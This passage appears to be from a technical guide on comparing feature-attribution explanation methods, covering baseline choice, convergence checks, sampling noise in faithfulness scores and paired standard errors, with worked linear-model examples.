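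If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, the effect of correcting one factor seems a better basis for choosing the reasons. But if either of two factors can trigger the same penalty and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither correction shows any effect. The lender may also need to test correcting factors in pairs. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline profile close to the approval threshold over that of a very strong applicant, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

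Comparing explanation methods requires enough samples or integration steps that each method's remaining error is small compared with the differences between methods. Using the same number of samples for every method may be unfair, because one may converge much sooner than another. Including two estimators of the same quantity is a useful check, because a large gap between them means that at least one has not converged or has a software error.

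Faithfulness scores can also have sampling noise, from random baselines, random changes or a random selection of steps along a curve, and rerunning them shows how much they vary. Computing the output at every step is slow for an image with thousands of pixels, so Møller and colleagues average over a random sample of steps. If the output lies between 0 and 1, their bound implies that about 740 steps are enough to estimate the insertion area to within 0.05 with 95 percent probability, whatever the curve looks like. The usual standard error gives a lower estimate, about 140 steps if the values along the curve have a standard deviation of 0.3.

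All methods should explain the same predictions and use the same random changes, as in a test of estimators. The standard error should then be calculated from the difference between methods on each prediction. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on average over 100 predictions, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across predictions. The standard error is 0.015, so the lead could easily be chance. It also helps to score a random ordering of the features, because a lead of 0.02 means little if the better method is only 0.03 ahead of a random ordering.

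Evaluators should repeat the comparison with a second plausible baseline and, if the intended use allows more than one reading, a second score. They should then report which results hold in every version and which change. For the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$, integrated gradients win with a zero baseline and the plain gradient wins with an average baseline, a difference that averaging the results would hide.

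If two methods still give different top features for an individual prediction, it is better to show both lists and explain what each measures. Averaging the attributions is not a sensible compromise. For the linear model, the average of $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 5)$ is $(2, 3)$, which is neither the effect of a one-unit change nor the contribution relative to zero.
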